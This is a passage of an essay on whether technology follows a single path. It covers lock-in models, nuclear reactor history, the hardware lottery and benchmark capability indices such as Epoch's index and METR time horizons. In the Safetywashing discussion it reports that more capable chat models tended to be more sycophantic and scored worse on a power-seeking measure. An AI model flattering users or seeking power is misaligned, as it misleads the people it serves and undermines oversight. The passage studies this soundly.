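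Simultaneous invention matters a great deal for pace, because if several groups are close to the same idea, one group that abstains delays it only until another succeeds. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley finds that the same pattern creates a problem for patent law. If patents should reward only what nobody else in the field could have invented, the United States should grant very few, but it was granting about 200,000 a year.

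### Competition as the selector

The blog post *technological inevitability* (2008) gives the usual explanation of why separate societies would move towards the same technologies. In this account, people adopt a technology because they stand to gain from it. A new technology creates opportunities, people notice and invest, some attempts fail and others succeed, and over time somebody realises the technology's full potential.

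In a 2015 article, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism, "military–economic adaptationism", in which armies and firms make real choices, but those that choose less competitive technologies lose wars or markets, or copy the winners. Over long periods, the surviving technologies look as if nobody had chosen them. Dafoe also argued that whether technology sets its own direction depends on the scale a historian studies, so two historians can reach different conclusions and both be right. One who studies a single workshop finds designers and customers arguing over alternatives, while one who compares whole societies over centuries may find that those arguments made little difference.

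Japan is a familiar example. Its rulers restricted the making of firearms during the long peace after 1600. American warships forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s, and within a generation a new government was industrialising and rearming. Milner and Solstad offer more systematic support in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed up the adoption of technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. Most states use technology that others invented. This evidence supports Dafoe's mechanism for the speed of adoption but is of little use for judging direction, since a state that hurries to copy its rival's weapons may be copying one of several designs that would have worked.

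Before global competition, technology diverged more. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas collects surprising cases from premodern societies and takes them as a sign that the technological tree has more viable branches than people assume. (A well-known example of divergence is ancient Mesoamerica, where potters put wheels on small clay figures but people did not use carts.) A determinist can reply that isolated societies could keep such differences and modern ones cannot. This reply has some force, but it makes the single path a product of rivalry, so an agreement among the rivals could widen the choice again. Competition also selects only for what it rewards, and a navy rewards different things in a reactor than an electricity company does.

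### Dosi's trajectories

Innovation researchers already used the word "trajectory" more precisely. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter wrote of "natural trajectories" in 1977, and in 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi gave the term its standard meaning by distinguishing trajectories from paradigms. A technological paradigm, by analogy with Thomas Kuhn's scientific paradigms, is a pattern for solving selected problems with selected scientific principles and materials. A technological trajectory is the ordinary progress engineers make within a paradigm as they improve the trade-offs they consider important.

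Dosi pictured a trajectory as a cylinder in a space of many technical and economic variables. In the notation used earlier, the paradigm confines the point *x*(*t*) to this cylinder. Engineers can move a little sideways, but most of their progress is along its length. They may also overlook possibilities outside it, which Dosi called an exclusion effect.

Technical merit alone may not settle the choice between paradigms, because each has its own measures of success and a new one often performs worse at first by the old measures. Dosi therefore gave a large role to companies' interests and existing skills, and to public agencies, including the military.

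Aircraft engine designers spent decades getting more power per kilogram out of piston engines that drove propellers. The jet engine began a new paradigm, with different limits on speed. Yet Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany invented it independently in the 1930s, as Potter notes, so a change of paradigm doesn't prove that people could have taken technology in any direction they chose.

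AI now has something like a paradigm: developers train large neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting many numerical weights) on large amounts of data, with increasing amounts of computing power. The single-trajectory claim is most plausible within this paradigm, because developers all use similar methods and chips. But steady progress within the paradigm doesn't settle whether developers had to adopt it or must stay with it.

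### How users and prices change the direction

In 1984, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made the sociological case that people choose technology's direction, with the bicycle as their main example. Their approach, the social construction of technology, starts from the groups that use or object to a device. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring, while women and older riders found it dangerous. The two groups were in effect judging different machines, and manufacturers tried many designs to please them.

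The air-filled tyre had a similar history. John Boyd Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not consider vibration a problem, and they laughed at the tyre until riders using it began winning races. They then saw it as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker argued that the development from the high-wheel bicycle to the modern one looks like a straight line only in hindsight.

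A determinist can point out that cyclists almost everywhere ended up with much the same machine, with two equal wheels and a chain. Perhaps the disputes over its design changed little except when it arrived. We cannot tell from one history whether this is right, because nobody can rerun it with different riders.

Economists try to get around this problem by comparing inventors who face different incentives. Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change treats research as an investment guided by profit. Inventors can profit by reducing the need for an expensive input (the price effect) or by making tools for an abundant one, since they can sell more of them (the market-size effect). A growing supply of university graduates can therefore lead companies to invent more technology for graduates to use.

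In 2012 Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and two colleagues applied the theory to clean and dirty energy. Researchers build on what already exists, so the dirty technology attracts more research because it is ahead. Carbon taxes and research subsidies can reverse this, but delay makes the switch more expensive. If clean energy is a close enough substitute for dirty energy, these policies can be temporary, because researchers will prefer clean technology without them once it is ahead.

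In 2016, Aghion and colleagues used car-industry patents from 80 countries to test whether fuel prices affect the direction of innovation. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, taxes included, patented more in electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less in combustion engines. Firms with a history of clean patents also tended to produce more of them. This is strong evidence that, at least for cars, people can change the direction of technology as well as its pace. A shortage of chips, including one caused by export controls, could likewise draw AI research towards methods that need less computing. That shift might lead to different capabilities, or only to the same ones at lower cost.

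### Arthur's adoption model

Path dependence means a later outcome depends on early, sometimes accidental, choices that become hard to reverse. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how it can arise even when everyone chooses sensibly. In a small version of his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time. Half are A-fans, who value A at 10 and B at 8, and half are B-fans, who value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value, for instance because users share know-how or spare parts.

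When A has *a* earlier adopters and B has *b*, an A-fan compares 10 + *a* with 8 + *b*, and a B-fan compares 8 + *a* with 10 + *b*. Each fan's choice depends only on A's lead over B, *d* = *a* − *b*.

| Lead of A over B | A-fan chooses | B-fan chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | A | A |
| 2 | A | Either (a tie) |
| −1, 0 or 1 | A | B |
| −2 | Either (a tie) | B |
| −3 or less | B | B |

Suppose that in a tie people keep to their favourite. Until one technology leads by 3, the lead depends on the order in which people happen to arrive, like a running count of heads minus tails. After that, both types choose the leader for good. Reaching this point takes nine adopters on average. There is a one-in-four chance that the first three adopters are all of one type and lock the market in immediately, and after 21 adopters about 94% of such histories have locked in. A and B are equally good, and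 each wins half of the locked-in histories.

In the model, the further one technology pulls ahead, the larger the subsidy needed to get people to adopt the other. Before anyone has adopted either technology, a government could persuade someone who naturally prefers A to take B with a subsidy of just over 2. When A leads by 10 adopters, the same person would want more than 12, and even someone who naturally prefers B would want more than 8.

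Arthur gave another example in which the worse technology wins. Everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3. B would match A after 30 adoptions each and be much better after 100. But the first person chooses A, which makes A better for the next, so nobody ever tries B.

These results depend on the model's assumptions. If the benefit from earlier adopters stops growing at 2, neither technology's lead can outweigh people's preferences, so both survive. The model also assumes that adopters never look ahead and that no company owns a technology and can cut its price to win early customers. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of lock-in stories, argued that when a clearly better alternative exists, somebody can usually profit by organising the switch. They also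 found only weak evidence that the QWERTY keyboard had beaten a much better layout. Arthur proved that accidental lock-in is possible, but showing that it happened in a real case requires separate evidence.

### The light-water reactor

Robin Cowan's 1990 study of nuclear power is one of the most detailed attempts to supply it. A nuclear reactor usually needs a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split more uranium, and a coolant, which carries away the heat. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Ordinary water absorbs some neutrons, so the fuel must be enriched uranium. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water as the moderator can run on natural uranium. In the early 1950s engineers had several such designs to choose from and little experience with any of them.

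The US Navy was the first to choose a reactor design, and it wanted one for submarines. Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme, favoured light water because it allowed a compact reactor. The United States could already produce the enriched uranium that light-water reactors need, because it had made nuclear weapons. The submarine *Nautilus* put to sea under nuclear power in 1955. The Navy also tried liquid sodium as a coolant in a second submarine, *Seawolf*, but had trouble with leaks and replaced that reactor with a light-water one.

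The American government wanted a civilian nuclear power station quickly, partly for prestige, and light water was the reactor design that engineers knew best. The Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957, grew out of naval work. The government then helped promote light water in Europe. From 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse lost money selling complete power stations at fixed prices, but the orders gave them experience and persuaded other buyers that the technology was mature. France gave up its own gas-cooled graphite design for light water in 1969. Cowan concluded that light water was entrenched by the time other designs were ready for the market.

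The Navy had the same role as the first few adopters in Arthur's model. It had good reasons to choose its reactor for submarines, but an electricity company doesn't need a reactor that fits inside a hull. Dafoe's mechanism explains the military choice well, since the Soviet Navy also put pressurised-water reactors in its first nuclear submarines. It explains power stations on land less well, since the Soviet Union built both graphite-moderated and water-moderated reactors, and Canada developed heavy-water reactors that it still uses.

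Cowan's claim that light-water reactors were inferior is harder to establish than his account of how they came to dominate. Engineers had decades of practice with light water and much less with the other designs, and a fair comparison would require similar experience with each. Path dependence tends to keep engineers from gaining that experience, which makes it hard to prove that the chosen design was the worse one.

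### The hardware lottery

A related process may have helped determine which AI methods are used today. In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, said that a research idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

For a long time, neural networks lost out to symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules. Researchers worked out backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, more than once between the 1960s and the 1980s. But a large network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications that can be done in parallel, and the ordinary processors of the time carried out instructions largely one after another. Symbolic AI suited this hardware better, and it also had programming languages such as Lisp and, for some years, computers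 built to run them.

Companies developed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw video game images quickly, without AI in mind. Drawing images and training neural networks both require many simple calculations in parallel, and in the 2000s researchers found that they could use GPUs for training. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, among other things. A year later another team trained networks of similar size on a few machines with GPUs.

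Chip companies now design processors specifically for the calculations that neural networks need most, so an unconventional method starts at a disadvantage. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an alternative way of organising a neural network for vision. In 2019 two Google researchers reported that some capsule network operations ran poorly on the standard chips and software. A team with an idea like this has to outperform the dominant method on equipment designed for it, or pay for its own equipment.

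Yet neural networks did eventually win. On the single-trajectory view, unsuitable chips delayed them for decades and gaming chips ended the delay, so hardware changed the pace of AI development but not its direction. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" supports this view with the observation that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computing eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem. But Sutton could compare only methods that researchers had seriously tried, and methods that never got suitable chips left few results.

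In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) look for decision points where small changes had large later effects, and for dead ends that show what else people might have built. Because they reject from the outset the assumption that AI's present state was inevitable, their approach is useful for finding alternatives but does not prove that good ones existed. The hardware lottery makes a different AI paradigm plausible, but no one knows how capable it would have become.

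### Technologies that people held back

People can also decline to build or use something that is within reach. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. They choose both when they invent something and when they adopt it. Jedlička complains that scenarios in which humanity gradually loses control to AI leave out these choices, since they include feedback that worsens the loss of control but none of the opposition that might slow or reverse it.

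AI Impacts has looked for cases in which people resisted a technology despite strong incentives to pursue it. Katja Grace, who founded the group, listed several in 2022, including human cloning, geoengineering, gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild population) and nuclear energy. Caution can hold back useful technologies, as another of her cases shows. For decades American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills roughly half a million people a year worldwide.

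When people abandon one technology while others advance, the direction of technology changes, so these cases count against the view that only pace is open to choice. But they are an imperfect guide to AI. Grace was looking for restraint, so her list can't be used to estimate how often restraint fails. Some of the incentives were also weak, since nobody expected human cloning to win a war or greatly increase a company's revenue. Restraint was less reliable where military advantage was at stake. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly ran a very large programme to make them. Nuclear power slowed in some countries and kept growing in others. AI has more commercial uses than any of these technologies, and anyone with suitable computers can copy a finished model in hours.

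### Changing the order of arrival

The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts much of the determinist case but still wants to steer technology. His "technological completion conjecture" is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If so, nobody can keep a dangerous technology away forever. But people may still be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive, and it matters a great deal whether a vaccine comes before the engineered virus it protects against. Bostrom therefore recommended differential technological development, which in his version includes slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones.

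Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, including Dafoe, developed the idea in 2022. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous. Defensive technologies protect people from its effects, as vaccines do. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar panels do for coal. Substitutes have the best record, since governments have supported low-emission energy for decades and its costs have fallen sharply.

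The main objection is that protective and dangerous uses often come from the same work. A biologist who learns how a virus evades immunity can help design a vaccine or a worse virus. A system that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Partly to make AI safer, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. The technique also made chatbots useful enough to sell.

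This objection is serious, but protective work can help without being perfectly separable. With the invented figures used earlier for pacing (danger 20 points away, capability rising by 10 a year and safety knowledge by 4), safety knowledge grows by 8 points before danger begins. Now add a research programme that contributes 1 extra point a year to safety and, as a side effect, *k* extra points to capability. The growth in safety knowledge by the time danger begins is

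20 × (4 + 1) / (10 + *k*)

With *k* = 1 this improves to about 9.1 points, even though half of what the programme adds goes to capability. The programme breaks even at *k* = 2.5 and does harm above that. Safety research should therefore be judged by comparing its side effects with the existing ratio of capability work to safety work. Even at *k* = 1, the programme brings the danger closer, from 24 months away to about 22, which is a real drawback if governments need the time to pass laws. Researchers seldom know *k* in advance.

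### Forecasting a century of technology

Bostrom's conjecture concerns the very distant future, and Fisher and Severini think that such predictions rest more on beliefs about history than on technical knowledge. Forecasters have to take a view on questions that expertise in today's AI systems does not settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will keep overcoming the obstacles to it.

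Past forecasts support their caution. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration. He predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics who extrapolate from curves have also forecast badly. In 2005 Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to the spread of the internet. He expected use to settle at around 72%, a figure he presented as notional. In the United States it has reached about 92%.

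There is a mathematical reason why such disputes last. An S-curve with ceiling *K* has the form

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where *m* is the midpoint and *r* the growth rate. Long before the midpoint the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is almost exactly K·e^(r(t − m)), which is exponential growth. Early data therefore fit both curves about equally well and carry almost no information about the ceiling. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects exponential progress to continue, accepts that each separate technology follows an S-curve. He argues that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, and that the whole series keeps accelerating. In Dosi's terms he is betting that a better paradigm will always arrive in time.

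Bloom and colleagues, economists cited by Fisher and Severini, estimated in 2020 that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so steady progress needs ever more researchers. AI that does research could change this, but no one can tell whether it will from data that predate such AI. Surveys of experts do not settle the question either. Bostrom relied on polls of AI researchers for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and in the version of the polls that Fisher and Severini examine, only 31% of those invited replied. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, where people who took the subject seriously were probably overrepresented.

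Adams's forecast also missed the rise of other energy sources, which he could not have foreseen from even a better projection of coal output. The world mines far more coal now than it did in his day, but it also runs on oil, gas, uranium and sunlight.

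## Benchmark statistics: can one number track AI progress?

Henry Adams based his law of acceleration on a single series, the output of coal. People who chart AI progress have scores from dozens of benchmarks, each useful only for a while, because a test cannot rank models that all fail it or all pass it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get close to full marks. Anyone who wants a longer trend has to combine tests that different models took at different times.

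A capability index tracks AI progress by giving each model a single score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index. How well it works helps test the one-scale claim, that a single scale can rank AI systems without losing much important information.

### How a capability index is built

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind Epoch's index. It resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. A logistic curve links them:

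score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the S-curve from the previous section, plotted against capability instead of time. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. If the slope is 2, a model only one unit above scores 88%. A benchmark with a steep slope therefore separates models of similar ability well, but it soon saturates.

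An example shows how the method links tests. An easy, a medium and a hard benchmark all have slope 1. Model A scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the medium one. Model B scores 88% on the medium one and 50% on the hard one. A's capability therefore equals the medium benchmark's difficulty, and B's capability is two units higher. Since A is two units above the easy benchmark, B is four units above it, and the formula predicts that B would score 98% on that benchmark, which it never took.

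Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered fewer than one in five of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. To fit the formula, they searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. Epoch AI fixes the published scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 165 is not "10% more capable" than GPT-5. In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but its practical value may vary.

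The index included 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model needs results on at least four to get a score. In November 2026, Epoch AI's Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry reported a switch to a Bayesian version of the statistical model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Epoch fits all the scores jointly, so an AI model's score can change when new data arrive, even if nobody has retested it.

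Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do. They assumed one for simplicity, then checked how well it predicted real scores. It accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. That is good enough for ranking models released years apart. But the index leaves out speed and price. Developer Q in the first section improved its cost-efficiency by 40 points and its coding by 10, and only the coding gain would raise its score on the index.

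### The arithmetic of a first component

One number can summarise many benchmarks only if models that score well on one tend to score well on the others. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

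Researchers usually summarise such patterns with the first principal component, the single weighted combination of test scores that accounts for most of the variation among models. Suppose there are five benchmarks and every pair has a correlation of 0.8. Rescale the scores so that each benchmark has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 5. The benchmarks are interchangeable, so the first component weights them equally, at 1/√5 each. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1.) Its variance has a part from each of the five benchmarks and a part from each of the 20 ordered pairs:

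5 × (1/5) + 20 × (0.8/5) = 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2

The first component therefore accounts for 4.2/5 = 84% of the variance. The other four components share the remaining 16%, with 4% each.

For *n* benchmarks that all correlate at *r*, the first principal component explains (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variance, which gets closer to *r* as *n* grows. A large first component is thus mostly another way of reporting a high average correlation. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The formula gives 81%, close to the 79.4% that the first component actually explained.

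### Factor studies from 2024 to 2026

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. A family is a set of models of different sizes built in much the same way. The first principal component of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first was close to an average of the benchmarks, while the other two emphasised reasoning and programming.

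Within a family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute bought about the same gain. This supports the picture of one path along which money sets the speed. Ruan and colleagues themselves describe families as differing only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Their equation is less restrictive than that:

S_m ≈ θ_f log(C_m) + ν_f

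Here *S* is a model's position in the space of components, *C* is its training compute (not its capability, as in the previous formula), and *θ* and *ν* are specific to the model family *f*. Since *θ* has one entry for each component, two families could move through the space in different directions as their training compute grows. A family trained mainly on code could gain more programming skill from each tenfold increase in compute than a family trained on general text.

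In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the first component to examine AI safety tests. Across 12 capability benchmarks, it accounted for 78.3% of the variance among 27 base models (models without further training to follow instructions) and 70.8% among 26 chat models. The researchers then scored every safety test so that higher meant safer, and calculated how closely the chat models' results tracked their general capability.

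The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It was −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text adventure games, and −66.8% for sycophancy, the habit of repeating the answer a user seems to want. The negative sign for sycophancy means that more capable chat models were usually more sycophantic. These models are now old, and the signs may have changed. But a general factor extracted from capability tests can rise while a quality people care about gets worse, and the index would show only the rise.

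Newer studies also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks, and treats it as a limitation of current tests, many of which measure the same thing. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a general creativity factor across six domains. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance among 83 models, and 76.8% after adjusting for fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). Creativity scores may therefore reflect more than reasoning, but the adjustment doesn't remove the other things newer or larger models have in common.

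Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used much of the data behind the index and found a smaller first component, which explained about half the variance.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models | 8 benchmarks | Nearly 80% |
| Ren and colleagues | 27 base and 26 chat models | 12 capability benchmarks | 78.3% and 70.8% |
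| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Index benchmarks created in 2023 or later | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations | 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |

The rows are not fully independent. For example, Zhu and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* both took their scores from Artificial Analysis. Researchers disagree about how many factors there are besides the dominant one. Zhu's review of earlier work includes a 2023 study that found three factors in 29 models and 27 tasks, and a 2026 study that found eight in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The number depends heavily on the rule for deciding which factors count. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results to unmet preconditions.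 One is a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities, which psychologists took decades to assemble for people.

### "Claudiness"

Epoch's analysis also found a second component, barely larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weight to tests of multi-step work, such as office tasks and operating a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 lowest.

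A barely significant component is weak evidence on its own. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their formula's errors, but they used essentially the same data. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The pattern's persistence is more persuasive. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows most generations of Claude scoring above their general score in software. The weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored within one point of their general score in that subject.

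Epoch's analyst uses the component to distinguish two explanations of why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can improve performance only by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want models that do everything.

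This difference matters more to the question of a single trajectory than the size of any component. In the deep world, the pace-only claim would be close to true of capabilities. In the contingent world, developers keep to one path because of what they choose to fund, and a developer with different customers could choose otherwise. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. The analyst takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

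### How unrelated skills can rise together

A large first component can arise without any shared ability. If five benchmarks test unrelated skills but developers work on all five every year, release date might account for 80% of the variance in each benchmark, with the rest due to independent luck. The correlation between any two benchmarks would then be √0.8 × √0.8 = 0.8, and the first component would account for 84% of the variance, as before. Training compute could produce the same effect. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

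Zhu tried to measure how much of the pattern comes from release dates. He used the 96 configurations in a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. (A configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort.) Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few models. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the true drop could be zero.

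Even on the central estimate, a dominant factor remains after the adjustment. This counts against the idea that scores rise together only because time passes, but it doesn't show what causes the factor. One possible cause is funding. A developer with more money than its rivals can buy better training data for mathematics, law and coding in the same month, and its models will then lead in all three.

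Zhu also tested how much information a reader loses by using a single number. For each of the four benchmarks that imitate paid work or multi-step tasks with tools, he predicted the scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those 11 accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors clearly did better with the linear methods that fitted best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees. A buyer comparing two models of the same age would lose a little information by looking only at the average.

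The choice of benchmarks limits all of these results. Epoch looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without any change in the models. The next section discusses who chooses the tests.

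The choice of models matters too, because a few developers with other aims hardly affect the statistics. Suppose that 95 of 100 models follow the pattern in the example, with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of benchmarks. In the other five models, from developers with different priorities, the five skills are unrelated. If both groups have the same average and spread, the overall correlation is

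0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.76

and the first component's share falls from 84% to about 81%. No one reading the second figure would suspect that one model in 20 didn't fit the pattern. Many such systems would not even enter the calculation, because they would have results on too few benchmarks. Epoch itself cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

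Epoch's analyst suggests checking whether scores follow the general component on a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models have not seen in training. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would distort the sample. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a candidate, EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI learns from experience. The first results suggest that AI struggles to do this. Low scores would not settle whether the benchmark follows the general component, because the models with the highest general scores might still do best at the game, which would support a single scale.

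### How fast the measures rise

Ho and colleagues estimated that the best available models gained 0.55 capability units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When they allowed the trend to change speed once, the best fit put the change in April 2024. The rate was 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 afterwards. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they required to count it as an acceleration. On simulated data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

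Epoch's "AI capabilities progress has sped up", which uses data up to December 2025, gives a rate of about 15 points a year since April 2024 on the published scale. A later Epoch page, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026 Data*, a second-hand report, gives roughly 8 points a year for the earlier period. The rate seems to have nearly doubled around 2024 and then stayed about the same. All these figures predate the switch to the Bayesian model, so they may shift a little.

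The most likely reason for the jump is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, although the jump is estimated to have come some months earlier. Reasoning models improved especially at mathematics and coding, which the benchmarks probably overweight. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore be a change of direction towards the skills the index counts most. *General capability*, the forum post cited in the first section, makes a related point when it calls benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that people design tests with current models in mind.

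METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, uses a different unit, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human professional. METR's first results, from March 2025, showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the work with a new set of tasks and found a similar doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but only 89 days for models released since 2024. At the first rate, the horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year, and at the second, about 17-fold.

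The 89-day figure calls for caution. In March 2026 METR corrected a setting in its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of early models by less. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks, so the newest models' horizons are the hardest to estimate. The seven-month figure combines two series, because METR did not test pre-2023 models on the new tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares an eight-hour horizon to the work of a new hire or outside contractor who lacks background knowledge, not to a day's work by an experienced employee.

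The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, with the fitted relation

horizon = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

A gain of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, so the horizon doubles roughly every four months. When Epoch launched the index, it offered a rule of thumb that 5 points correspond to one doubling. At 14 to 15 points a year, that rule gives about the same answer. This is not independent confirmation, because Ho and colleagues fitted the relation to METR's horizons and both measures rely heavily on software and reasoning.

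### Differences between domains

Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each score is rescaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the scores cannot show whether some fields advance faster than others. They can show that a model is better at mathematics than its general score implies, or that one developer's models have started to catch up in a field.

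METR's time horizons suit this purpose better because a minute of human work means the same thing in every field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from nine existing benchmarks.

| Domain | Horizon of the best models in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
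| Operating a computer or a website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Calculated by a different method | About 20 months |
| Understanding video | No meaningful horizon, because longer videos are hardly any harder | None |

Time horizons differ across domains much more than most of their growth rates do. In computer use, the horizon was about 50 times shorter than in software and mathematics. That is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling the gap is nearly two years, in line with METR's estimate. If the growth rates stay equal, computer use will remain that far behind software. Tesla's self-driving horizon only doubles in 20 months, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold, so the gap between them widens.

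These estimates are rough. For many benchmarks, METR had only an overall score and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Some leaderboards leave out the best models. People may also build benchmarks in fields where they expect quick progress, which would hide slower progress in other fields. The tests cover almost none of the skills required for management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

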